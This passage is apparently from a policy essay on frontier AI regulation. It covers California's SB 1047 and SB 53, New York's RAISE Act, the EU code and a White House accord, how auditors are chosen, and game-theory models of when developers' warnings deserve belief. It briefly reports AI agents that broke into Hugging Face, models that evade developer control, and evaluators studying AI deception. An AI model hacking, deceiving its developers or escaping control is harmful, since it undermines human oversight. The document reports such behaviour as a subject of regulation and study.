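This argument works less well the bigger the disaster. A company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion in damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it about a tenth of the incentive it should have. A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to sue. One might therefore expect a company that feared the worst to want more enforcement in advance. On the other hand, Anthropic was accepting liability for catastrophes, which the Townhall columnist complained was missing from Amodei's essay two years later.

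A week after the amendments, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. Musk supported the bill. The amendments had mostly persuaded Anthropic, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the weakened bill.

GZERO Media (2024) reports that on 29 August OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the federal AI Safety Institute test their new models before release. The California senate gave SB 1047 its final approval the same day. The voluntary agreement was convenient for the companies while the governor was deciding whether to sign a compulsory law, but such agreements take time to negotiate, so the timing may be a coincidence.

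Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system made important decisions about people or handled sensitive data. The second objection resembles what critical scholars say about bills on catastrophic risk. Here it helped defeat a bill that the biggest developers disliked, and California got no law about important decisions made by AI in its place.

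### California's second attempt

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. One of its leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had criticised SB 1047 in print, and Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in her start-up. The group's June 2025 report favoured transparency, whistleblower protection and third-party checks. Wiener used much of it in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after his veto.

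| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
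| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 and SB 53 describe nearly the same danger, but SB 53 imposes much lighter duties. Under SB 1047, a company that had spent $500 million on computing to train a model could have faced a $50 million penalty for a first violation that caused serious harm. Under SB 53, it would face $1 million. Legislators can evidently accept a frightening description of a problem without accepting a demanding remedy.

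The definition also determines which harms the law cannot cover. Suppose biased hiring software costs a million applicants $2,000 each in lost wages, for a total of $2 billion, twice the threshold. SB 53 still wouldn't cover those losses, because it counts toward the threshold only damage to property or loss of property in a single incident, and only if it happens in certain ways, such as through a weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

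Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, saying that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and other leading developers already did. Early in 2024, a former congressional staffer had told Wei and colleagues in an interview that large companies might want regulation that matched their existing practices, because it would cost them little and force competitors to do as much. SB 53 fits that description quite well, but a company worried about less careful rivals would also want it.

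The law makes the promises enforceable, because a company can now be fined for breaking its own framework. But a company that no longer wants to keep a promise can legally withdraw it by rewriting the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

In August 2025, OpenAI instead asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. It got part of what it asked for, since SB 53 lets the state's emergency office accept some federal reporting rules in place of its own. After the signing, OpenAI praised this way of aligning state and federal rules, and Meta called the law a positive step. Several trade groups had opposed the bill, and Andreessen Horowitz still objected to a state regulating how companies develop AI.

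The July 2025 draft would have required outside audits every year from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement in September, shortly before the final vote. The governor's experts can't have been the reason, because they had spoken well of third-party checks. The trade groups had an obvious interest in the change, but so did any supporter who remembered the veto and wanted a bill Newsom would sign. Unlike in 2024, nobody has publicly admitted that the deletion was connected to a particular company.

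Newsom's explanation for the veto doesn't explain why he signed SB 53. That law still applies only to models trained with enormous amounts of computing power, and its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Like the vetoed bill, it doesn't cover a small model, even one that is just as dangerous. He may have decided that a narrow law was acceptable if companies could comply at little cost, or that leaving AI unregulated had become harder to defend.

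Because the revenue threshold spares start-ups nearly all of these duties, Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 counts against the narrower accusation of capture.

### New York, Illinois, Brussels and the White House

New York's RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored, lost its strongest duties in much the same way. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass death or $1 billion in damage. It set fines of up to $10 million, and up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

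Illinois's SB 315 and the auditing laws that California passed in 2026 revived the idea of outside auditors. Illinois used the same $500 million revenue threshold as SB 53. Revenue is a better measure of whether a developer can afford an audit than of whether its model is dangerous.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is broader than the American laws discussed here. It has a chapter on copyright, which those laws don't cover, and one on safety that lists four dangers every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Meta refused to sign any part of the code, and Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

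Birhane and colleagues say that the code's drafters, who had help from industry, weakened it at each stage until protection for human rights was optional. The final text asks companies to consider threats to fundamental rights but doesn't put them on the compulsory list. This is the best example in these texts of what critics of existential-risk talk fear, because catastrophic dangers stayed on that list while rights were dropped from it. In the code's defence, the AI Act has separate rules for uses such as hiring, so European law still covers a biased recruitment system even if the code doesn't.

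The accord that Trump and six companies signed in September 2026 is the weakest of these texts. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the accord lists only what companies "should" do.

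The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* (2026) says the pact's auditors would check whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and the companies would try to stop their tools from hacking "in unintended ways". These measures would catch agents like those that broke into Hugging Face. But a system for monitoring the faces of a whole city may work exactly as intended, and an auditor applying this test would have to pass it.

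| | Danger it names | Who chooses the outside auditor | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage | The developer | Bias, copyright, jobs |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or injuries, $1 billion in damage | Nobody, as it requires no audit | The same, and any duty to keep a shutdown switch |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as SB 53 | Nobody | The same, and the ban on risky releases |
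| EU code | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation | The developer, with exceptions | A compulsory assessment of threats to rights |
| White House accord | Hacking, weapons, systems that defy their designers | The developer | Penalties, and harm from systems that work as intended |

The European code exempts a developer from using outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exemption is sensible while the profession is so small, but it gives a company that dislikes evaluators little reason to help the profession grow.

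All five texts focus on catastrophe or on AI that misbehaves. This agrees with a paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, described in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The paper found that the industry's proposals for outside assessment mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harm to civil rights. It also warned that audits could become "regulatory moats", meaning rules that protect established companies.

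### A brake in Anthropic's words

A company's own draft bill reveals its preferences better than its reaction to someone else's bill. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a federal bill that Anthropic had reportedly been showing people in private. The bill disappointed Wiblin, who hosts a podcast sympathetic to worries about AI catastrophe.

The draft would let the government halt the training of a dangerous model, which no American law discussed so far does. But the conditions are demanding:

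- The commerce secretary would have to approve a detailed case personally and take it to one particular federal court in Washington.
- The government would have to show an imminent risk, and explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe.
- It would have to prove that no milder measure would work, and the judge would give no weight to the regulator's opinion.
- An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would then have to prove everything again.

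The draft requires the government to establish a risk that is "present or impending", and Wiblin isn't sure that a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would qualify. A judge could reason that something with a 90% chance of not happening isn't impending. If the draft had said "a substantial risk", the same evidence would probably be enough.

The draft would also stop states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports, which would cancel most of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted. Anthropic had endorsed one of those laws.

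Strict conditions are defensible because halting a training run could cost a company a fortune, and an administration might use the power against a developer it disliked, which is a plausible worry for Anthropic. Still, the company has warned in its essays that dangerous capabilities could arrive within months and that political institutions are too slow. Requiring the government to explain when a catastrophe will happen before it can act fits poorly with those warnings. Legislators should compare the essays with the draft, clause by clause, before accepting either as Anthropic's position.

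### Who picks the auditor

An auditor's conclusions depend partly on what they agreed to look for. ABC News reports that experts, including former government evaluators, thought the companies were trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson said that people want to know AI is safe, "and that starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

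Anthropic's reply doesn't fully answer the criticism, because a company can want regulation and also want to write the test. OpenAI's reply nearly accepts the criticism. OpenAI has also said that laboratories and assessors should agree on the scope of an assessment beforehand, and that assessors should then control their findings. This protects an assessor who finds something embarrassing, but not one who wants to look outside the agreed scope.

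Letting a company choose its auditor can bias the result even if every auditor is honest. If five auditors each have an independent 20% chance of missing a particular flaw, one picked at random will miss it 20% of the time. But the chance that at least one of the five misses it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A company that can get a preliminary opinion from all five and hire the most reassuring one could therefore get a clean report about two-thirds of the time.

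Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, add that many assessors are small and depend on contracts from the companies they assess. They cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud. An assessor's staff may also own shares in an AI developer they used to work for, or hope to work for one later.

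Publication is the other point of conflict. As of 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Amodei had said the month before that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The two companies worried that people working inside their offices would carry trade secrets to rivals.

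Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before could control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new ones. Its first embedded evaluator was to be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. If Faculty counts as new, it may need Anthropic's approval to publish its reports. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

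The agreements that OpenAI signed with four evaluators on 16 November show such terms in practice. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the terms for Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and they may explain how the cuts affect their conclusions. They can publish what they learn from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it in another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, they can say that it declined.

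These terms are better than critics had reason to expect in October, but they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access, as thezvi points out. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the stronger pledge, which is an easy way to replace a demanding commitment with a looser one.

The rule about employees is more restrictive than it sounds. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three people in October for mishandling company information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them, even when a clause guarantees the evaluators' editorial independence.

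Many people would rather take the choice away from the companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the three developers instead want to set up an authority modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. But FINRA answers to a federal agency that can overrule it. Without such an agency, nobody could overrule the AI authority.

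The obvious agency is the federal testing centre, which has changed its name again to include "Super Intelligence" and is struggling. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It hired a director in April and fired them within days, has no permanent head, and has stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems. Two former officials said its staff now report informally to the White House. Some hope this will bring the centre more money and attention, while others fear officials will alter or suppress findings to please the industry.

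A government that chooses auditors can choose them for their politics. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members have long worried about AI. Eastland says those ties had nearly made the whole idea of AI auditors unacceptable to Trump. So a White House that distrusts the movement might exclude the people with the most practice at looking for deception in AI systems, just as a developer might exclude the people most likely to find it.

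Even an auditor whom everybody trusted would have trouble judging whether a model is safe. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, says it is very difficult to learn much from test results beyond the setting of the test. The way auditors are chosen could still be improved. In the example with five auditors, drawing one by lot would bring the chance of missing the flaw back from 67% to 20%, provided that neither the companies nor the government had chosen the five.

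## When a warning deserves belief

Outside auditors can check some of what a developer says about its models, but legislators often have to decide whether to believe a warning before anyone has checked it. The developer usually knows more about the danger than they do and wants something from them. Economists have modeled this kind of situation for decades. Their work can't identify honest companies, but it helps to work out how much a statement should change a listener's mind, and which acts an insincere company would lose too much by copying.

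### What talk alone can convey

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). An informed sender sends a free, unverifiable message (cheap talk) to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. The paper proves that in equilibrium the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that messages can convey more when the two sides' interests are more alike. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof, but the theorem stands.

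Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT, works through a simple version. Applied to a developer and a regulator, it looks like this:

- The risk from a model is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The developer knows the number and the regulator doesn't.
- The regulator chooses how strict to be, also from 0 to 1, and wants strictness to equal risk. Its loss is (strictness − risk)².
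- The developer wants rules that are stricter by an amount b. Its loss is (strictness − risk − b)².
- Both of them know the value of b.

If b = 0.1, the developer may fear the danger slightly more than the regulator does, or it may gain slightly from rules that burden its rivals. The results are the same either way.

A developer's exact risk figures can't be credible when it could get the rules it wants by exaggerating. If the regulator believed any number it heard, a developer that knew the risk was 0.5 would say 0.6. A regulator that expected this would subtract 0.1, so the developer would say 0.7, and so on.

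A regulator can believe two vaguer messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". It then sets strictness at the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the risk is exactly 0.3, the developer wants a strictness of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both options, so it has no preference between the messages. At any lower risk it prefers 0.15, and at any higher risk it prefers 0.65, so it has no reason to lie.

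The 0.3 comes from a rule that gives each cutoff from the two before it:

next cutoff = 2 × current cutoff − previous cutoff + 4b

After cutoffs at 0 and 0.3, the next is 0.6 − 0 + 0.4 = 1, the end of the scale, which leaves no room for a third message. A third is possible only when b is below 1/12, or about 0.083. With b = 0.05, the developer could credibly distinguish three ranges, with cutoffs at about 0.13 and 0.47.

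Nothing the developer says is informative when b is 0.25 or more. At b = 0.25, a developer whose model is harmless, with a risk of 0, wants a strictness of 0.25. That is halfway between 0, which the regulator would choose if it knew the truth, and 0.5, which it would choose if it knew nothing. With any larger b, even this developer would rather keep the regulator ignorant.

The developer's bias doesn't get it stricter rules on average. With b = 0.1, the regulator chooses 0.15 in 30% of cases and 0.65 in 70%, which averages 0.5, the same as if it had heard nothing. But the bias does leave the regulator less informed. The regulator's average loss is 0.083 without any message and 0.031 with the two messages, but it would be zero if the regulator knew the risk. The developer would also be better off if it could commit to reporting exact figures.

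The model also has an equilibrium in which the regulator ignores everything the developer says. The developer then has no reason to match what it says to the risk, so the regulator is right to ignore it. A legislature that dismisses every warning as marketing could lead developers to issue the empty warnings it complains about.

### Speaking against interest

Now suppose the developer wants rules that are 0.1 laxer. By symmetry, the cutoff moves to 0.7.

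| | Developer wants stricter rules | Developer wants laxer rules |
|---|---|---|
| It reassures | Risk is below 0.3, regulator chooses 0.15 | Risk is below 0.7, regulator chooses 0.35 |
| It warns | Risk is above 0.3, regulator chooses 0.65 | Risk is above 0.7, regulator chooses 0.85 |

A regulator that knew nothing would choose 0.5. A warning from the developer that wants strict rules moves that choice by 0.15, while a warning from the developer that wants lax rules moves it by 0.35. Statements against a speaker's known interest carry more information. If a company has lobbied for licensing, its claims that a model is safe deserve more attention than its warnings, and the reverse is true for a company that has lobbied against licensing.

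This only works if the listener correctly identifies the speaker's interest. Suppose the regulator thinks a developer wants laxer rules, but the developer secretly wants rules that are 0.1 stricter. It will warn whenever the risk is above 0.5, so the average risk when it warns will be 0.75, but the regulator will respond as if it were 0.85. A developer that wants regulation therefore has a reason to look as if regulation would hurt it. Sacks and Kayser-Bril disagree about whether the companies that warn want regulation.

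Developers also compare one danger with another, and talk can convey more about a comparison. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and a buyer will buy at most one. The seller always wants a sale but doesn't care which good it sells, so the buyer can believe what the seller says about which is better. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves both buyer and seller better off.

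In the same way, a developer that wants public money for safety research, and gains equally whatever the research is about, could credibly say that cyberattacks are a bigger danger than biological weapons. But a developer that would lose more from a law on hiring software than from one on loss of control has a stake in the comparison, so its ranking of those two dangers is poor evidence. Wolitzky also questions how robust the result is, because a sender with even a slight preference between the two answers may just give the one it prefers.

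A regulator could also ask two developers with different biases. In theory, it can learn the whole truth by threatening that, if their answers conflict, it will impose an extreme rule both would hate. But real regulators can't credibly make that threat, and the developers might agree on a story beforehand.

### From words to probabilities

In these models the listener knows what the speaker wants. Outsiders are more often trying to work that out, and for this they can use Bayes's rule:

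odds of sincerity afterwards = odds before × (share of sincere actors who would do this ÷ share of strategic actors who would)

Here "strategic" covers only actors that don't believe their own warnings. The table starts from even odds, and its numbers are only illustrative.

| What the outsider sees | Sincere actors who would do it | Strategic actors who would do it | Probability of sincerity afterwards |
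|---|---|---|---|
| A warning | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| A costly act | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| No costly act | 50% | 90% | 36% |

Given the warning, the probability that the actor is sincere is (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 56%. Given the act, it is (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 83%. The act is better evidence of sincerity, even though fewer sincere actors perform it than give the warning, because very few strategic actors do.

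Repeated warnings from one company are weaker evidence than the same number of independent warnings, because a strategic company that gained from the first will probably gain from the rest. Five independent warnings would raise the probability from 50% to 78%, so five from the same company should raise it less.

People can also apply the rule correctly and still disagree. After seeing the costly act, a critic who started at 10% ends up at 36%, and an admirer who started at 90% ends up at 98%.

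### Four kinds of cost

Political scientists have sorted the costly signals that states send into four kinds. James Fearon described two in 1997, and Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more by asking when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has applied all four to AI, and the examples here are adapted from its list.

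| Type | When the actor pays | Does keeping its word reduce the cost? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, to nothing | Publicly promising to test every model, and facing embarrassment or fines for skipping a test |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building a testing laboratory |
| Instalment costs | Later, over time | No | Committing to years of outside verification |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers some or all of the money | Designing models that are easier to interpret, which makes later safety checks cheaper |

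Most real acts combine several of these types of signal. A developer that lets evaluators work in its offices pays to set them up (a sunk cost) and then for their time (instalments). It also ties its hands, because the evaluators may catch it breaking a promise.

To find out which costs people find convincing, Quek surveyed 1,707 American adults in December 2017. They read that Country X had threatened war over some territory, at a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and judged how likely it was to carry out the threat. Each person read about only one type of cost. These are the average credibility scores, from 0 to 6:

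| Cost of the threat | Sunk | Tied hands | Instalment | Reducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.42 | 4.45 | 4.00 | 3.11 |
| Low | 2.99 | 4.18 | 3.85 | 4.04 |
| High | 4.27 | 4.91 | 4.35 | 4.95 |

For the first three types, people found a low-cost signal no more credible than one that cost nothing, perhaps because a small cost suggests that the sender isn't determined enough to bear a larger one. For reducible costs, credibility rose with each increase in cost.

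The experiment doesn't show that reducible costs work best overall. Scores for the threats that carried no cost ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on the wording, so comparisons between columns are unreliable. Participants also judged an imaginary country's threat, which is very different from a company's safety promise. And the experiment measured what people believe, which may differ from what they should believe.

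In theory, too, token costs add little. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) models a sender who can destroy money as well as talk. As the amount the sender can destroy shrinks towards zero, the possible outcomes approach those of cheap talk alone.

A large cost can also fail to show sincerity. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) studied how the American government might convince rival states that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They think sunk and instalment costs are poorly suited to this, because an aggressive government would gain more from being trusted than a restrained one would, and so would accept larger costs to win that trust.

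The same could be true of companies. Suppose a regulator's trust is worth $60 million to a sincere developer and $100 million to an insincere one that plans to abuse it. If a testing laboratory costs $70 million, only the insincere developer will build it to win that trust. No price would lead only the sincere developer to build it.

A deposit could help distinguish a sincere developer from an insincere one. Patell and Guest suggest putting assets in escrow, where a third party holds them and returns them only if the owner keeps its word. With a deposit of $120 million, the sincere developer loses only some interest, while the insincere one would lose $120 million to gain $100 million by breaking its word. However, somebody independent would have to decide whether the developer had kept its promise, and Patell and Guest note that there is little precedent for using escrow this way.

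They raise two further problems that also apply to companies. AI may make its owner so rich that a cost that looks large today becomes trivial, so $120 million might not restrain a developer that expects to earn $100 billion. Intentions can also change. A founder may make a promise sincerely and then lose control of the company to shareholders who never made it.

Costly signals can also be too expensive for sincere actors. The developer that wants rules 0.1 too strict could make exact figures credible by destroying money equal to 0.2 times the risk it reports, in the same units as its losses. Exaggeration would then cost more than it gained. But its average loss would be 0.11, compared with 0.09 if the regulator ignored it and about 0.04 if it sent the two free messages, so it would rather be ignored than pay this much to be fully believed. A missing costly signal is therefore weaker evidence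 of insincerity than it may seem.

### What reputation adds

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that a company's declaration of good intentions signals those intentions only if companies that make such declarations also tend to behave well. Anything else outsiders can see a company do, or fail to do, may be a signal under the same condition.

Suppose ten developers publish safety frameworks and nine follow them. A published framework is then a good sign that its developer follows it. If customers start to demand frameworks, and twenty more developers publish one but only five of them follow it, the share who follow their frameworks falls from 90% to 47% (14 of 30). The first ten developers haven't changed their conduct, but outsiders can now infer much less from their frameworks. Rosenstock points out that a signal can mislead without anyone intending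 it to, so outsiders can check how well it matches conduct without accusing anyone of lying. She also warns that a company may be unable to send the most reliable signals and still compete.

Somebody has to find out about developers' conduct. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models a world with no regulator, in which developers make safe or unsafe products. Users can adopt every product, adopt none, or follow the advice of a news source, either a free one that guesses or a paid one that investigates.

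If all users follow a source that is right with probability q, making a safe product is more profitable when

(2q − 1) × (developer's gain from a user) > extra cost of safety

With the researchers' values of 0.4 for the gain and 0.1 for the cost, safety is worthwhile if the source is right 90% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, which is more than the cost. If the source is right only 60% of the time, the result falls to 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and safety is no longer worthwhile.

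In many runs of the simulation, product safety rises and falls in a cycle. Good reporting makes unsafe products unprofitable, so most products become safe. Users then stop paying for the reporting and adopt every product, which makes unsafe products profitable again. In 38.6% of more than a million starting positions, the system instead collapses, with every developer making unsafe products and no user adopting them.

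Correia da Fonseca and colleagues considered only harm to a product's own users, who can punish a developer by leaving. But a hospital hit by a cyberattack may never have been a customer of the company whose model helped the attackers. Reputation is also a weak restraint on a developer whose first serious mistake could be a catastrophe, because people may have no chance to punish the developer afterwards.

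Journalists have incentives too. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, added regulators to a similar model and let commentators choose whether to investigate. When commentators always reported accurately on developers, users could rely on them, and developers made safe products without strict regulation. When commentators had a choice, investigating paid only if

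(share of users who listen) × (chance that a guess is wrong) × (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong) > cost of investigating

If everyone listens, guesses are wrong half the time, and the reward and penalty are both 1, the left side is 1. Commentators will then investigate at a cost of 0.5 but not 5.

This is discouraging for anyone judging claims about distant catastrophes. A newspaper that wrongly says a chatbot gives safe medical advice may have to print a correction within weeks, but it risks little by guessing whether AI will escape human control in ten years.

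### What outside checking adds

Checking limits how a developer can mislead people. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts cheap talk with the case where the sender's information is verifiable, so the sender can withhold it but can't lie about it.

When published results can be verified, silence is informative too. Suppose an auditor checks every test result that developers publish, and developers want lax rules. Those with the lowest risks publish first, to stand out. The average risk among those still silent rises, so the safest of them then have a reason to publish too. This continues until a regulator can assume that a silent developer is hiding bad results.

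The argument fails if the regulator doesn't know whether the developer has run the test, because a silent developer may have no result. A rule that makes developers disclose which tests they have run could therefore be useful even if it lets them keep the results private.

Outside checks also make costly acts better evidence of sincerity. In the Bayes example, 10% of strategic actors performed the costly act. If some of them had faked it, and outside evaluators exposed enough fakes to cut that figure to 5%, the act would raise the probability of sincerity to 91% instead of 83%.

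### Costs that come back, and honest mistakes

An act that looks costly may pay for itself. Even a strategic developer would give up $100 million in sales by withholding a model if doing so brought $120 million worth of publicity. This makes it hard to interpret Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release. According to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, the company released a 244-page document about the model, explained that its hacking abilities were too advanced for general release, and gave selected technology partners access. Anthropic gave up sales to other customers but also publicized how capable its model was. To judge such an act, outsiders should subtract what the company gained, including publicity, recruits and a higher share price, from what it gave up, and ask whether an insincere company would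 still have accepted the remaining loss.

A sincere but mistaken actor can pass all of these tests. In the cheap-talk model the developer knows the risk, but real developers only have estimates. An executive who wrongly believes that AI is about to escape human control may warn against her own interest, put up a deposit and welcome inspectors. An executive who wrongly believes that her AI model is safe may also put up a deposit and welcome inspectors.

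Suppose sincere warnings turn out to be right 60% of the time and strategic ones 30%. If a warning is equally likely to be sincere or strategic, it has a 45% chance of being right. If the speaker then makes a sacrifice that raises the probability of sincerity to 83%, the chance that the warning is right rises only to 55%, so an outsider learns much more about the speaker's sincerity than about the danger.

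Hearing a warning from more sincere people doesn't necessarily make it much more credible. People who fear AI may choose to work at the companies that warn about it, and people who don't may choose other companies. The members of each group then train together, read the same research and can make the same mistake, so agreement among a hundred of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who reached the same conclusion separately.

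## Testing the record of companies and governments

Five tests are useful for comparing what companies and governments have done with what they have said:

- **Cost borne:** what did the actor give up, after subtracting what it gained by doing so?
- **Consistency across audiences:** do investors, legislators and the public hear the same thing? Some variation is innocent, since investors ask about revenue and legislators ask about weapons.
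- **Private documents against public words:** people write more freely when they don't expect outsiders to read it, although whoever releases a document has usually picked one that helps their side.
- **Persistence when incentives change:** does the actor say and do the same things after an election, a share sale or a rival's success?
- **Support for rules that bind oneself:** does the actor support a costly rule when legislators might really pass it?

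The last test is unfair to companies that say AI is safe, because a company that sincerely believes this will oppose safety rules just as an insincere one will. A better test is whether the company would accept liability. If it believes there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that its models cause a $10 billion disaster, its expected liability is $100,000 a year, which it could easily afford. If it secretly thinks the chance is 1 in 100, its expected liability is $100 million a year.

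In the verdicts below, evidence is "weak" if a sincere actor would be up to twice as likely as a strategic one to do what was observed, or the reverse. It is "moderate" if one would be two to five times as likely as the other, and "strong" if the ratio is higher. These are rough judgements. The record is also very uneven, because Anthropic has just published a long prospectus and its chief executive writes essays, while much less is public about Nvidia. Critics can find fewer contradictions when a company discloses little.

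### Promises that depend on rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) shows that the company had already been loosening its policy before it dropped that promise. In 2023 Anthropic said it might relax its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it extended this exception to any case in which another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

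Other developers had similar clauses. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) compared their risks in some way with those of rivals' models. Google had moved slightly against the trend that September by deleting a sentence that made its safeguards depend on what others did, though it kept a comparison with rivals' security.

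The argument for these clauses is that safeguards on one model achieve little if people can easily switch to an equally capable model without them. Williams and colleagues find this intuitive, but doubt that a company can tell when it is true. The company would have to judge a rival's capabilities, learn about safeguards the rival may keep secret, and show that relaxing its own safeguards would not add to the total danger. In 2025 Anthropic was not even sure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold for stricter protection.

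Even a correct comparison can mislead. Suppose a rival's chatbot has 10 million users and gives dangerous medical advice to one in 100,000 of them, or 100 people. If a company with 100 million users relaxes its safeguards to the same level, it endangers another 1,000, although its model is no worse than one already on the market. Small increases in risk also compound. If each developer in turn accepts 10% more risk than the last, risk is 61% higher after five increases.

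A strategic company would like such a clause because it could keep the credit for its promise and avoid the expense, but a sincere company might also want one because slowing down alone can be the worst outcome. OpenAI said it would publicly acknowledge any use of its clause and stay more protective than the rival, and Anthropic said it would ask the American government to intervene. Companies that only wanted an excuse would have had little reason to add these conditions, so the clauses alone aren't evidence for either motive.

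Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge altogether is harder to defend. The pledge was valuable because it was supposed to hold even if rivals raced ahead, and Anthropic withdrew it when they did. The withdrawal is a good reason not to rely on the company's voluntary promises, but only weak evidence that the company doesn't believe in the danger, since people can fear a danger and still refuse to fall behind their rivals.

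### A report card and its authors

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest attempt to compare companies' conduct. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. The best grade on plans for existential safety was a D+.

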